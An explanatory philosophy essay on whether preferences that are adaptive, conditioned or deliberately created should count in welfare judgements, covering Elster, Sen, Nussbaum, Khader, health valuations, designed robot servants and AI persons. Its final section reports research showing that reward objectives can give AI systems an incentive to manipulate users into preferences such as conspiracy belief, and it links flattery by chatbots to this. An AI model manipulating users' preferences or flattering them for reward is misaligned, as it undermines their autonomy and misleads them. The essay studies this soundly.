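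If we count preferences because they are evidence of what is good for people, the cause of a preference matters when it makes that evidence unreliable. Ann's brother would have put her off mushrooms however much she might have enjoyed them, so her disgust is no evidence that she would have disliked them anyway. Teachers often fail to give a taste for reading to pupils whom books bore, so a lasting taste for it is some evidence that reading suits the person. But even an unreliable cause can change what is good for someone. Mushrooms now make Ann retch, which is a reason to help her lose the disgust, if she wants to, and to serve her something else until she does.

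We might instead count preferences because they express people's own choices. On this view, someone else's control over a preference matters most when the preference affects other people. Suppose a cult leader has conditioned 60 followers to want his statue in the town square, and 50 other residents want a fountain. If all these preferences are equally strong, the statue wins by 60 to 50, and the leader has in effect multiplied his own influence by 60. Leaving out the followers' wish for the statue prevents this. But this is no reason to leave out their wishes for food, sleep and medical care.

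If we leave out a preference, we also have to decide what to count in its place. This is easy for Ron, because he wants to recover. For the followers, we could count no preference about the square at all, or try to work out what they would have wanted if they had never met the leader. A follower who joined last year may remember preferring a fountain, but one whose parents raised her in the cult has no earlier preference to return to. Without the cult, she might have had a different home, friends and interests, so anyone who corrects her preferences has to rely partly on their own view of what she should want.

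## Should preferences adapted to poor options be discounted?

Poverty can change what people want, much as a cult leader does, but without anyone intending it. People who see no chance of getting something may stop wanting it, and a welfare measure based on satisfied preferences then records no loss. An adaptive preference is one that formed because the person's options were poor.

The political theorist Jon Elster introduced the term. His chapter "Sour grapes", in the volume edited by Sen and Williams, begins with the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Judged by the fox's own preferences, keeping the grapes from him does him no harm. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

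The same circle can appear in public decisions. Suppose a council can build one new clinic. The north of the town already has a clinic, and its residents' preferences for a second add up to 10. The south has never had one, and its residents gave up hoping for one long ago, so their preferences add up to only 2. If the council goes by these totals, it will build in the north. The southerners will then have even less reason to hope, and the next clinic will probably go to the north as well.

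### Adapting, planning and learning

Elster defines adaptation narrowly, as an unconscious process that relieves the frustration of wanting what one can't have. Someone who has just missed a promotion adapts if he comes to feel, without noticing why, that the top job was never worth having. If he instead tells himself that his superiors fear his ability, he has misjudged the facts and still wants the job. If he sees that he is frustrated and sets out to enjoy the free time his present job allows, Elster calls this character planning.

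Elster has no objection to character planning, which the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. It also tends to work better than adaptation. People who plan try to see more good in what they have, whereas people who adapt usually belittle what they lack and often end up wanting less than they could get.

Learning from experience also differs from adaptation. Suppose a farm worker doesn't want to move to the city, moves anyway and comes to prefer it. He may have learned what city life is like, or merely got used to it. Elster's test is to imagine sending him back. If he would soon prefer the farm again, he had only got used to the city. Otherwise he probably learned something, and his later preference deserves more weight because he has tried both. Elster recognises that the test is imperfect, since an addict's preference can also be irreversible.

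Another of Elster's tests concerns how preferences change when options disappear. The fox may reasonably stop caring about the difference between two fruits he can no longer get. But if losing the grapes makes him switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries, good sense doesn't explain the change. Elster also points out that if someone knows she is free both to do a thing and not to do it, her wish to do it can't be due to a lack of alternatives.

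Some people have the opposite tendency and want whatever they lack. Elster takes an example from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, retold here with loaves and cheeses. A man has half a loaf and one and a half cheeses, and he always accepts a trade that gives him more of whichever he has less of. He trades first for three quarters of a loaf and half a cheese, then for a quarter of a loaf and three quarters of a cheese, then for three eighths of a loaf and a quarter of a cheese. Each trade looks like an improvement to him, but his food shrinks from two units to five eighths of a unit. Elster thinks adaptive preferences are the harder problem because curing this man would make him both freer and better fed, while curing the fox may make it freer but less happy.

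### The Industrial Revolution

Elster asks whether the Industrial Revolution in Britain was a good thing if it made people want more than it gave them. Suppose we can measure the total satisfaction that pre-industrial and industrial life would each give, first by the wants people had before the revolution and then by the wants they had after it.

| | Old way of life | Early industry | Industry with wider benefits |
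|---|---|---|---|
| By people's earlier wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| By people's later wants | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The move to early industry lowers people's satisfaction from 10 to 6, yet they would not go back, because their wants have changed and the old life would now give them only 3. A utilitarian who relies only on how people rank these lives gets no answer, since the ranking depends on whether we ask before or after the move. One who adds up satisfaction has to say that people should have stayed as they were.

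Elster found that verdict unacceptable. He thought a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction, and observed that we don't want to solve social problems with large doses of tranquillisers. He quoted Friedrich Engels, who wrote that the cosy life before industry "was nevertheless not worthy of human beings".

Elster admitted a gap in this argument. People's discontent may have come from inflated hopes rather than from wanting more. A study of American soldiers found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more common. Frequent promotions may have led soldiers to expect too much, or they may have ended soldiers' habit of not wanting promotion. A utilitarian can discount disappointment that rests on a false belief, just as Harsanyi corrected the false belief of a patient who wanted the wrong drug. If inflated hopes explain enough of the discontent,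 satisfaction may not have fallen once we correct for them, in which case the example doesn't count against utilitarianism. Elster doubted that a moral theory should depend on such facts, but he left readers to judge how serious the gap was.

The example gives a reason to widen people's options even when this makes them less content, but not to ignore what villagers want while they still live in the village. To justify ignoring those wants, we would need to show that outsiders know better than the villagers what the villagers would want with more options.

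### Sen and Nussbaum on deprivation

Amartya Sen is less concerned with how a preference formed than with what the person lacks. In their introduction, Sen and Williams say that someone living under severe oppression may not have the courage to desire freedom. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* illustrates his argument with very sick people, who may say, and believe, that their health is fine. Sen has also argued that women often adjust their preferences to their second-class status. He concludes that we should ask not only how satisfied people are but also what they are able to do and be, which he calls their capabilities.

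LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* uses a wider idea of adaptation than Elster's. It describes people as having adapted when their sense of well-being is higher than their circumstances warrant. A girl who has never met a woman who can read may never have wanted to learn, but she could still count as adapted under this definition. She wouldn't fit Elster's example, in which the fox first wants the grapes and then stops wanting them.

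The philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of central capabilities for governments to secure. She accepts that such a list goes against many preferences women have, or seem to have, about their own lives. Vasanti, one of the women she discusses, stayed for years in an abusive marriage before she left. A government that followed Vasanti's apparent preference to stay during those years would have had no reason to help her leave.

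To limit the paternalism, Nussbaum makes capability the political goal, so people don't have to use what the government secures. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may be equally thin, but only the person fasting could eat. A government that aims at capability brings food to the starving person and lets the other keep fasting.

A test of how a preference formed and a test based on a list of basic goods give different results:

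| Case | Suspect because of how it formed | Suspect because a basic good is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A well-paid manager misses a promotion and, without noticing why, comes to despise the top job | yes | no |
| A woman who can't afford school stops wanting it without noticing why | yes | yes |
| A woman who can't afford school trains herself to stop wanting it | no | yes |
| A monk with plenty of food decides to fast | no | no |

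The list seems the better guide to who needs help. Both women need a school, and nobody would refuse the second one because she had managed her disappointment more deliberately than the first. The manager needs nothing. But anyone who uses a list must defend what is on it, and can no longer claim to count only what people want.

### When adapting is reasonable

Adapting to what is possible is often sensible. Suppose Bob hoped to be a concert pianist, injured his hand and gradually came to love teaching. He would never have loved it without the injury, but it would be absurd to discount that love for this reason. Almost everyone's tastes in food, work and company depend partly on what was available to them.

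On one defence of adaptive preferences, their weight depends on the person's own appraisal of them. If Bob thinks about how he came to love teaching and is content to go on loving it, the preference gives him as much reason to act as any other. If he finds that he is only hiding his disappointment from himself, it gives him less. This test works for Bob, but like Christman's condition it works poorly for people whose upbringing taught them to approve of that upbringing. Requiring them to reflect with full knowledge of every life they might have led wouldn't solve the problem, since nobody could do that.

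Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that adaptation does not explain what is wrong with the preferences that trouble philosophers. We can test this by keeping a preference the same and changing its cause. Suppose two women each want to give most of their food to their husbands and go hungry. One grew up where wives always did so. The other grew up in a rich and equal society and took up the idea on her own. If the first woman's preference worries us because she is hungry, the second woman's should worry us too, so adaptation is not necessary for a preference to be a problem. And if Bob's adapted love of teaching doesn't worry us, adaptation is not sufficient either.

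*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) replies that some adaptive preferences involve an error in reasoning. The fox, for example, may be making one if he treats the height of the grapes as evidence about their taste. We can correct such errors as we would any other mistake, but doing so doesn't help a woman who reasons well from what she has seen of the world and is still hungry.

### Choosing the best of bad options

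The philosopher Serene Khader accepts that some adapted preferences call for outside help, but she doesn't think they show a failure to reason or choose. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book, she defines an adaptive preference by three conditions:

- It is inconsistent with basic flourishing, that is, with a minimally good human life.
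- It formed under conditions that do not support basic flourishing.
- We believe that the person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

Khader's definition does not require the bad conditions to have caused the preference, because she wants to avoid treating people as mere products of their circumstances. She keeps the idea of flourishing vague so that outsiders and the people they hope to help can work out together what it means locally.

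She also describes three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that a choice among poor options shows what someone would want if she had better ones. They overlook trade-offs, as when a woman risks HIV because she could lose her income and physical safety if she refused her husband. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a deprived one.

The first mistake matters a great deal for preference utilitarianism. Suppose a girl would put a good job at 10, early marriage at 4 and destitution at 0. If no jobs exist, she marries. She still prefers the job she couldn't have, so by her own preferences she is badly off, though someone who looked only at her choice would conclude that she got what she wanted. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) uses this kind of case to defend preference utilitarianism, and argues that its critics have misunderstood what a preference is. People can be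 reconciled to their lives and still prefer better ones, even if they don't pursue them. On this view, preferences do sometimes adapt, but less often than many writers suggest. This defence seems right about the girl, but not about the southerners who have stopped wanting a clinic.

In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader warns against theories on which oppression itself makes people less autonomous. Some of these theories make decent social conditions a requirement for autonomy, and others rule out autonomy for anyone who has absorbed the belief that she counts for less. We usually defer to people's decisions about their own lives because we think those decisions are autonomous, so theories that make oppressed people less autonomous by definition give others less reason to listen to them.

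Khader thinks this does practical harm. Officials who assume that girls leave school because they lack ambition may try to raise their ambitions, when the girls are leaving because of violence at school or because marriage offers more security than any job they could get. Forcing a girl to stay may expose her to that violence or take away her only way out of extreme poverty. Khader wants early marriage to end, but argues that it may make sense to remove the option only if the girl has another that is realistic and that she sees as realistic.

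Khader's book argues that adaptive preferences aren't non-autonomous because calling them non-autonomous leads to bad policies. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to this step, since the premise could be true even if the conclusion is false. The review also questions why we should call a preference adaptive when the only thing wrong is the set of options. Both objections are fair, but Khader's practical warning about policy still holds. A girl whose upbringing has limited what she can imagine wanting may still know far better than a visiting official what will happen to her if she refuses to marry.

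### What people say about their health

If people adapt to poor health, surveys that ask them how healthy they are will make deprived groups look better off than they are. This seems to happen in India. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* notes that wealthier Indians tend to report more illness than poorer ones, although death rates and life expectancy usually show that the poor are in worse health.

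People may underreport illness because they don't know they have it, not because they have lowered their standards. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, compared what people said about hypertension and lung disease with diagnostic tests on the same people. The self-reports greatly understated both diseases. Hypertension often has no symptoms, so someone who has never had her blood pressure taken may not know she has it, and a doctor's visit would correct her answer at once.

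Expectations do seem to play some part. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a national survey from 1995–96 that recorded older people's disabilities, illnesses and ratings of their own health to look for groups whose ratings differed even when their recorded health was similar. They found that the region where women lived generally made a significant difference to how they perceived their health. We would expect this if people judge their health against what is normal around them, though it doesn't show that anyone gave up a wish for better health.

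The evidence about disability raises the opposite worry, that outsiders may think people's lives are worse than they are. In 1978, the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman asked 29 people whom accidents had paralysed how happy they were, on a scale from 0 to 5. Their average was 2.96, which was above the middle of the scale but below the 3.82 average of a comparison group of 22. In 1999, Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54 per cent called their quality of life good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger contrasted this with the bleak view that most outsiders take of such lives. We can't generalise from either sample to how disabled people as a whole feel.

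Such answers have several possible explanations. Disabled people may have learned that their lives contain more good than they once expected, while the public thinks only of what they have lost. They may have lowered their hopes, as Elster's fox did. Or they may use the scale differently, so that "good" means good for someone in their condition. Elster's distinction between learning and adaptation matters here because learning makes an answer more reliable and adaptation makes it less so. We cannot tell from the answers alone which has happened. It would be unfair to assume adaptation just because people are happier than we think we would be in their place, since that would treat our ignorance of their lives as evidence against their answers.

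### Patients' values and the public's

Health services have to decide whose view to use. Many compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they produce. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poorer health gets a weight in between. One way to find this weight is to ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with a given condition. If the answer is five, the weight is 0.5.

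Suppose the public gives a condition a weight of 0.5, while patients with the condition give it 0.8. A service is considering two treatments that cost £60,000 each. One cures the condition for someone who will live another ten years. The other keeps a patient with the condition alive for an extra ten years without curing it.

| Treatment | QALYs by the public's values | QALYs by patients' values |
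|---|---|---|
| Cure for ten years | 5 | 2 |
| Ten more years with the condition | 5 | 8 |

Each treatment costs £12,000 per QALY by the public's values. By the patients' values, the cure costs £30,000 per QALY and the extra years cost £7,500. So if patients have adapted, using their values makes a cure harder to justify and extending their lives easier to justify. Using the public's values does the reverse, and implies that ten more years for someone with the condition are worth only half as much as ten more years for someone in full health.

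Using the public's values for cures and patients' values for extra years would give patients the higher figure each time, but the results would be inconsistent. Keeping someone alive for ten years with the condition would produce 8 QALYs, and curing it for those ten years would produce another 5. The total is 13, although ten years in full health are worth only 10.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. In its standard method, patients describe their own health in a questionnaire, and a sample of the general public provides the values for those descriptions. If a patient reports severe pain, NICE therefore scores how bad it is using the public's values rather than her own.

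The usual argument for this is that the public pays for the service and any member of the public may need it. The practice also prevents patients' adaptation from reducing the value of a cure. But adaptation can still affect how patients describe their health. A patient who has lived with pain for years may tick "moderate" where someone new to it would tick "severe".

In his view of learning, Elster gives more weight to the preferences of people who have tried both options. This counts against the public's values, because most of the public have not lived both with and without a disability, as people who became disabled in adulthood have. But people disabled from birth have also known only one kind of life, and this hardly makes them poor judges of how well their own lives go.

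Experience may also change what people care about. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that because some experiences transform us, the same adaptive preference can be bad for someone from one point in time and good from another. Suppose a climber loses the use of her legs and comes to care more about music than she ever did about climbing. Before the injury she would have thought this a terrible exchange, but afterwards she may not. If so, more information about life in a wheelchair would not reconcile the two views, and a health service that assigns her condition a single value has to favour one of them.

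### Satisfaction and the claim to help

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a worn-out hip, and an operation would let both of them walk without pain. Bob has adapted to the pain and rates his life at 8 out of 10. Ann has not, and rates hers at 4. After the operation, each would give a rating of 9. If the hospital ranks patients by how much satisfaction they would gain, Ann goes first, because she would gain 5 points and Bob only 1.

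This may be right if Ann really is suffering more, since her misery is as real as her worn-out hip. But suppose Bob is content only because nobody he grew up with ever got such an operation. If hospitals always go by satisfaction, people from his neighbourhood will wait longest because they have waited before. To prevent this, the hospital can judge the strength of Bob's claim by how badly he walks rather than by how content he is. It can do so without assuming that he is lying or deceived about how he feels.

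Discounting Bob's satisfaction in this way gets him more help, but if his preferences were discounted too, the surgeon could dismiss his refusal of the operation as another result of his low expectations. His claim to the operation doesn't justify that. The hospital can offer it to him on the same terms as to Ann, let him talk to people who have had it, and accept his answer. If he refuses because he can't afford six weeks without wages, paying him for those weeks will help more than trying to persuade him that he wants to walk.

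## What if preferences are created or changed so that they can be satisfied?

A person can become more satisfied even if their circumstances don't improve, as the patient who got used to a painful hip did. Nobody planned that change, but someone who wanted to raise aggregate welfare could cause similar changes on purpose.

Zinke points out in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that we can satisfy a preference either by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. If Ann has a banana and would rather have an apple, we can find her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. A sum of satisfied preferences gives no reason to choose one over the other. If her preference for an apple has a strength of 5, giving her one adds 5 to the total, and so does getting her to prefer the banana just as strongly. If persuading her costs less than the apple,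 persuasion is the better policy by this measure.

Zinke thinks it is sometimes right to change a preference. A teenager longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve, so her parents might encourage her interest in painting. A couple can afford only one honeymoon and want to spend it together, but one prefers the sea and the other the mountains. A friend who wants both to be satisfied has to persuade one of them to change their preference.

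People often want others to leave their preferences alone, and this wish is itself a preference. Zinke replies that we could first remove that wish and then change the preferences it protected, leaving no wish to frustrate. But this assumes that a wish stops counting once it is gone. If Ann wanted nobody to change her preferences, whoever removed that wish did what she didn't want.

Zinke also imagines a preference adjustment machine. It deletes every unsatisfied preference of anyone who plugs in, and gives them maximally strong preferences for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the users want it to be even. The machine produces the most satisfaction those people could have, so a simple sum implies that everyone should plug in. To avoid this, Zinke suggests satisfying people's actual preferences first, and changing only those that we can't satisfy.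 This rule gives plausible answers about the singer and the machine, but Zinke concedes that preference utilitarianism offers no reason to adopt it. Its appeal seems to come from the value of autonomy, which a sum of satisfied preferences leaves out.

### Replacing a person's desires

The philosopher Richard Arneson described a less extreme case in 2006. He imagined that he was married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would remove these desires and make him want only casual sex, sermons, mindless work and television, and he would be more satisfied over his life as a whole.

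Suppose that without the pill he would satisfy desires worth 80 and fail to satisfy desires worth 20. With it, he would satisfy new desires worth 90 and have no others. Several rules give different advice:

| What counts | Without the pill | With the pill | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All satisfaction minus all frustration, while each desire lasts | 60 | 90 | take it |
| Only the desires he has before choosing | 60 | −100 | refuse |
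| Only frustration, while each desire lasts | −20 | 0 | take it |
| Only frustration, including that of desires the pill removed | −20 | −100 | refuse |
| As in the first row, with a cost of 50 for losing his desires | 60 | 40 | refuse |

Counting only existing desires protects Sam and the mountain biking, but then it is hard to explain why we should introduce a child to music. A child who has never heard a cello has no desire to play one. We could say that she already wants to enjoy herself, or is already disposed to enjoy the cello. We would also have to count desires that people will have later whatever we do, since a man of twenty may not yet care about his pension. But a career, a marriage or a move to the city changes much of what someone goes on to want, so a rule that ignores every desire that depends on the choice leaves out a lot of what makes such choices turn out well or badly.

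In 1998 the philosopher Christoph Fehige defended the view that only frustrated preferences count. He imagined painting the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and giving someone a pill that makes her want it to be red, and he thought this did her no good. In an example from Parfit, quoted by Zinke, someone is offered an injection of an addictive drug. The addict would have an extremely strong desire for another dose every morning, and would always have one to hand. Simply summing satisfaction and frustration would make those mornings a great benefit. Fehige's view explains what is wrong with the offer, because it treats them as at best harmless.

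This remedy has a serious drawback: it implies that a life with no desires, because it contains no frustration, would be better than a long and happy life with one small disappointment. As the table shows, the rule protects Arneson only if a desire can still be frustrated after the pill has removed it.

The last row adds a value for keeping one's desires. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who rejects preference theories of well-being, has suggested that keeping them matters because the more someone manipulates his values, the less the future person is him. A change then benefits him only if the gain in welfare outweighs the loss of identity. Chappell thinks replacing desires is sometimes clearly good, as when people don't marry the first person they fall in love with, or when children develop new interests. But identity may not fully explain what is lost when a desire is replaced. A woman who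 falls out of love with her husband is still the same person, with the same memories and sense of humour, even if he was what she cared about most.

Adding such a cost seems the best of these remedies, because it protects people's attachments and still permits a change that benefits them enough. But a person's preferences don't determine whether the cost should be 50 or 20, and at 20 Arneson should take the pill. The cost should also be small or zero for someone who wants the change, such as a man who would love to be rid of his jealousy, because he loses nothing he wants to keep.

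### Expensive tastes

People can also acquire desires that are harder to satisfy. In 1981, Ronald Dworkin discussed someone who deliberately cultivates an expensive taste, such as one for champagne. He used the case to argue against the view that justice requires everyone to have equal welfare, since other people would then have to give up resources to keep the champagne drinker as satisfied as they are.

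Suppose Ann and Bob both like beer, and £100 would satisfy either of them fully. They have £120 between them, so with £60 each they both reach a satisfaction of 0.6. Ann then trains herself to want champagne and needs £150 for full satisfaction. If satisfaction rises in proportion to spending, there are at least three ways to divide the money:

| Aim | Bob's money | Ann's money | Bob's satisfaction | Ann's satisfaction |
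|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal satisfaction | £48 | £72 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Highest total satisfaction | £100 | £20 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Equal money | £60 | £60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Dworkin thought that others owe Ann nothing extra, and he favoured equal resources, which here means £60 each. Maximising total satisfaction would give her less than £60, because champagne produces less satisfaction per pound than beer. This favours people with cheap tastes over people with expensive ones, so anyone who expected officials to maximise the total would have a reason to learn to like beer.

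G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that it matters whether the person could have avoided the taste. He described Fred, who loves fishing, and Paul, who loves photography. Fishing is cheap and photography is expensive, so Fred can easily afford his hobby and Paul can't. Paul could afford to fish, but he hates fishing and couldn't have helped hating it. Cohen thought an egalitarian should subsidise Paul's photography because his position is bad luck, but that Ann has no such claim because she chose her taste.

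Dworkin answered that Paul is glad to love photography, and that people can't reasonably treat their own convictions about what is worth doing as a handicap. He would make an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have. In 2004 Cohen replied that Paul can be glad he loves photography and still be unlucky that cameras cost so much. This seems right about Paul, who is complaining about prices, not his own character. Cohen's reply is harder to apply in general, because few tastes are as purely chosen as Ann's or as unchosen as Paul's. For example, someone may have grown up with champagne and then made no effort to enjoy anything else.

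### Beings designed to want to serve

The pill replaces desires that Arneson already has, but a designer could instead give a new being convenient desires from the start. A rule that protects existing desires doesn't forbid this, because none are replaced. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends the practice for robots with intelligence like ours and the moral standing of persons. He imagines a robot that finds the look and smell of clean laundry as rewarding as people find an orgasm, and arrives at the door hoping to do some washing. He argues that such a robot isn't a slave, because it does not work against its will. He compares it to a retriever, which people have bred to love fetching. He thinks that letting the dog fetch does it no wrong, and that this would still be true if the dog were more intelligent.

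The usual objection is that the same reasoning would permit breeding humans to love drudgery, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Petersen shares the intuition that this would be wrong, but he argues that the main ethical theories either can't explain why or give an explanation that doesn't extend to robots. An Aristotelian can say that breeding humans to do laundry diverts them from their natural function, but a robot has only the function its designers give it. For a Kantian, the answer depends on whether the launderer is capable of autonomy. If it is, it would be wrong to prevent it from pursuing its own harmless aims. If it isn't, using it is no more wrong than using a washing machine.

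A utilitarian might object that the robot could have had a richer life. Petersen answers that it couldn't have, because a robot with a philosopher's interests would be a different robot. He argues that building the laundry robot adds a contented life to the world without taking anything from anyone. He admits that this reasoning leads towards what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion excellent lives.

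Petersen sets limits too. He says that nobody may own the robot, and that if its own reasoning leads it to stop wanting to do laundry, making it continue would be slavery.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza proposed in 2020 that any AI system that deserves human-grade moral consideration should have a proper appreciation of its own value. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, illustrates this with Klara, the Artificial Friend in a Kazuo Ishiguro novel, who would gladly give her life to improve her owner's life even slightly. He calls her creation an atrocity, although nobody in the story is unhappy that she exists. In a more extreme example, from a Douglas Adams novel, a talking cow recommends cuts of its own body to diners and cheerfully goes off to shoot itself.

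Schwitzgebel argues, among other things, that failing to recognise other people's worth is a serious moral fault, and that it would be odd if everyone deserved this recognition except oneself. He concedes that a classical utilitarian will probably disagree. His argument is strong against the cow, which values its life less than a dinner, but weaker against the laundry robot, which could refuse to die for a clean shirt and insist on being treated as an equal while still loving to wash.

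Schwitzgebel and Garza have another objection that does apply to the laundry robot. A person who is happy to wash dishes for a living has usually had a childhood in which to try out values and reject those of their parents. They think a designed person should have a similar period of exploration before committing to a job.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that creating a willing servant impairs its autonomy, even if the servant is joyful, never acts immorally and could leave at any time. He is mainly concerned with a servant whose basic desire is to do what humans want. It vacuums because someone wants a clean room and cooks because someone wants to eat, so all its aims derive from another person's. Bales compares it to a wife, described by the philosopher Thomas Hill, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see, though even she must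 have some wishes of her own, while the servant has none.

Bales also objects to how the servant gets its desires. Human desires have outside causes too, so he needs to explain what makes this cause illegitimate. One answer, taken from Alfred Mele, is that a desire is compelled if its owner could not in practice shed it. People may be unable to shed their desire for food, but they can give up many others. Bales prefers to say that designers disrespect a being's agency when they direct it toward their own wishes and so treat it as a tool.

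Bales suspects that designers could avoid impairing a being's autonomy by choosing its goals for the sake of its own flourishing and leaving it free to decide how to pursue them. Pruss (2026) is stricter. He argues that nobody has a right to impose a purpose on a person's life, even the purpose of living freely. This would rule out designing digital persons altogether, since designers can hardly avoid shaping such a person's basic desires.

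A defender of willing servants can point out that the servant would not otherwise exist, so creating it doesn't make it worse off. Bales replies that an act can wrong someone without making them worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is away from the table may do her no harm, but he still wrongs her. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's case of a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery, which seems wrong even if the child's life is better than no life. But the child will hate being a slave, while the willing servant won't hate its work. Kavka's case shows that parents can wrong a child by creating it, but to show that creating a willing servant wrongs the servant, Bales still needs his claim that autonomy matters even for a being that doesn't miss it.

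### Does design discredit the preference or the designer?

We can condemn the designer and still count the robot's wish, just as we can condemn the psychologist who conditioned Jack to love opera and still let Jack go to the opera. Bales leaves open how we should treat servants that already exist. That is compatible with Petersen's view that if disposable clothes made laundry unnecessary, it would be wrong simply to deny the robot its washing.

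A robot's desire to do laundry can't justify designing it to have that desire. Suppose a company can build a robot that wants only to do laundry, with a satisfaction of 10, or one with many interests, with a satisfaction of 7. Adding up satisfaction favours the first, but only because the company would choose a desire that is easy to satisfy. The preference adjustment machine raises the same problem, except that its user already exists. To compare the designs without relying on the desires they create, we need another standard, such as the range of things each robot could do and value.

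The preference itself is suspect when it increases the designer's influence, as the followers' wish for a statue did for the cult leader. If a man builds ten robots that each want whatever he wants, as strongly as he does, counting their wishes gives his own eleven times the weight. A sum of self-regarding utilities (s) avoids this problem by leaving out the robots' wishes, which are about his projects rather than their own lives, though it would still count any pleasure they took in his success. The laundry robot is different because it wants to do the washing, so satisfying that wish can be part of its own good.

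### AI systems that can change their users' preferences

A system that interacts with people for long enough may change what they want, whether or not its designers intend this. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formally model this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts in steps. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward function that scores each step.

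Their extension, a dynamic reward Markov decision process, adds a set of possible cognitive states for the user. A cognitive state, θ, covers everything that affects how the user evaluates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R(θ, step), and the system's actions affect the next θ as well as the next state of the world. Designers therefore have to choose which θ should score each step. If θ₀ is the user's state at the start, θₜ the state at step t and θ_H the state at the end, three possible totals are

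Initial reward = Σₜ R(θ₀, step t)

Real-time reward = Σₜ R(θₜ, step t)

Final reward = Σₜ R(θ_H, step t)

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary state. Ordinary Bob scores being shown the theories at −100, and converted Bob scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 in either state and that the system runs for five days.

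If the system shows Bob the theories every day, the real-time total is −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so a system that maximises real-time reward will convert him. The total by final reward is 500, because the converted Bob also approves of the first day in retrospect. The total by initial reward is −500, so a system that maximises initial reward will leave him alone. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, that system will keep him one, and convert him back if he ever recovers.

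Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a weakness in each:

| Which preferences score the system's actions | With the ordinary Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment (real-time reward) | converts him | rewards making users easier to satisfy |
| Those he has at the end (final reward) | converts him | ignores what earlier selves wanted |
| Those he has at the start (initial reward) | does nothing | can lock in early preferences |
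| Those he would have had without the system | does nothing | gives no credit for improving on that course |
| Those he has at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | does nothing | rules out helpful influence |
| Those he has now, looking only one step ahead | does nothing | can still favour influence that pays at once |
| One set that the designers pick as correct | depends on the set | requires a moral judgement |
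| All the sets he could have, each of which must accept the result | does nothing | may permit only inaction |

The incentive to change people remains even if only their initial preferences count. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. If his initial preferences are the standard, the system should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he becomes.

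Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably help either. Carroll and colleagues consider cases with two sets of preferences, where the user can't return to the first after moving to the second. They prove that a long enough plan will always include the change if the system can earn a higher average real-time reward after it than before. For example, if the change raises the user's satisfaction from 5 to 6 a day, it makes up for a one-off loss of 200 after 200 days. A shorter plan would exclude this change, but it can favour clickbait, which pleases users at first and later destroys their trust.

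These objectives resemble some existing training methods. A recommender system trained to maximise clicks scores each recommendation by the user's state at that moment, which is close to real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's judgements of answers they have already read. Carroll and colleagues compare this to final reward and suggest it may explain why chatbots flatter people.

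The objective in the last row of the table applies the Pareto principle to one person's possible selves, each with a different set of preferences. The system may act only if none of Bob's possible selves would prefer inaction to the result. Among the options that remain, it chooses one where no self could do better without another doing worse. For Bob, only inaction remains, because his ordinary self objects to any conspiracy theory.

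We cannot tell from the scores alone whether inaction is right. Suppose the system gives a child cello lessons that she hates at first and later loves, with the same scores of −100 and +100. Many people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own example, and conclude that we may not be able to identify the right objective from the formal structure alone.

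Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that following the Pareto rule would often mean inaction in practice. They regard influence on preferences as unavoidable, so they want to limit it. In their framework, a system seeks to improve the user's well-being within several constraints. One limits the conflict it may cause between the user's momentary wants, goals, identity and values. Another limits how much the user would, at the end, regret the whole course of events.

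The second cap would not protect Bob, because as a conspiracy theorist he has no regrets. His protection would have to come from the limits that Kanwal and Tran also want on manipulation and distorted beliefs. They leave open how large each permitted effect can be, so whoever sets the limits must make the moral judgement that Carroll and colleagues could not avoid.

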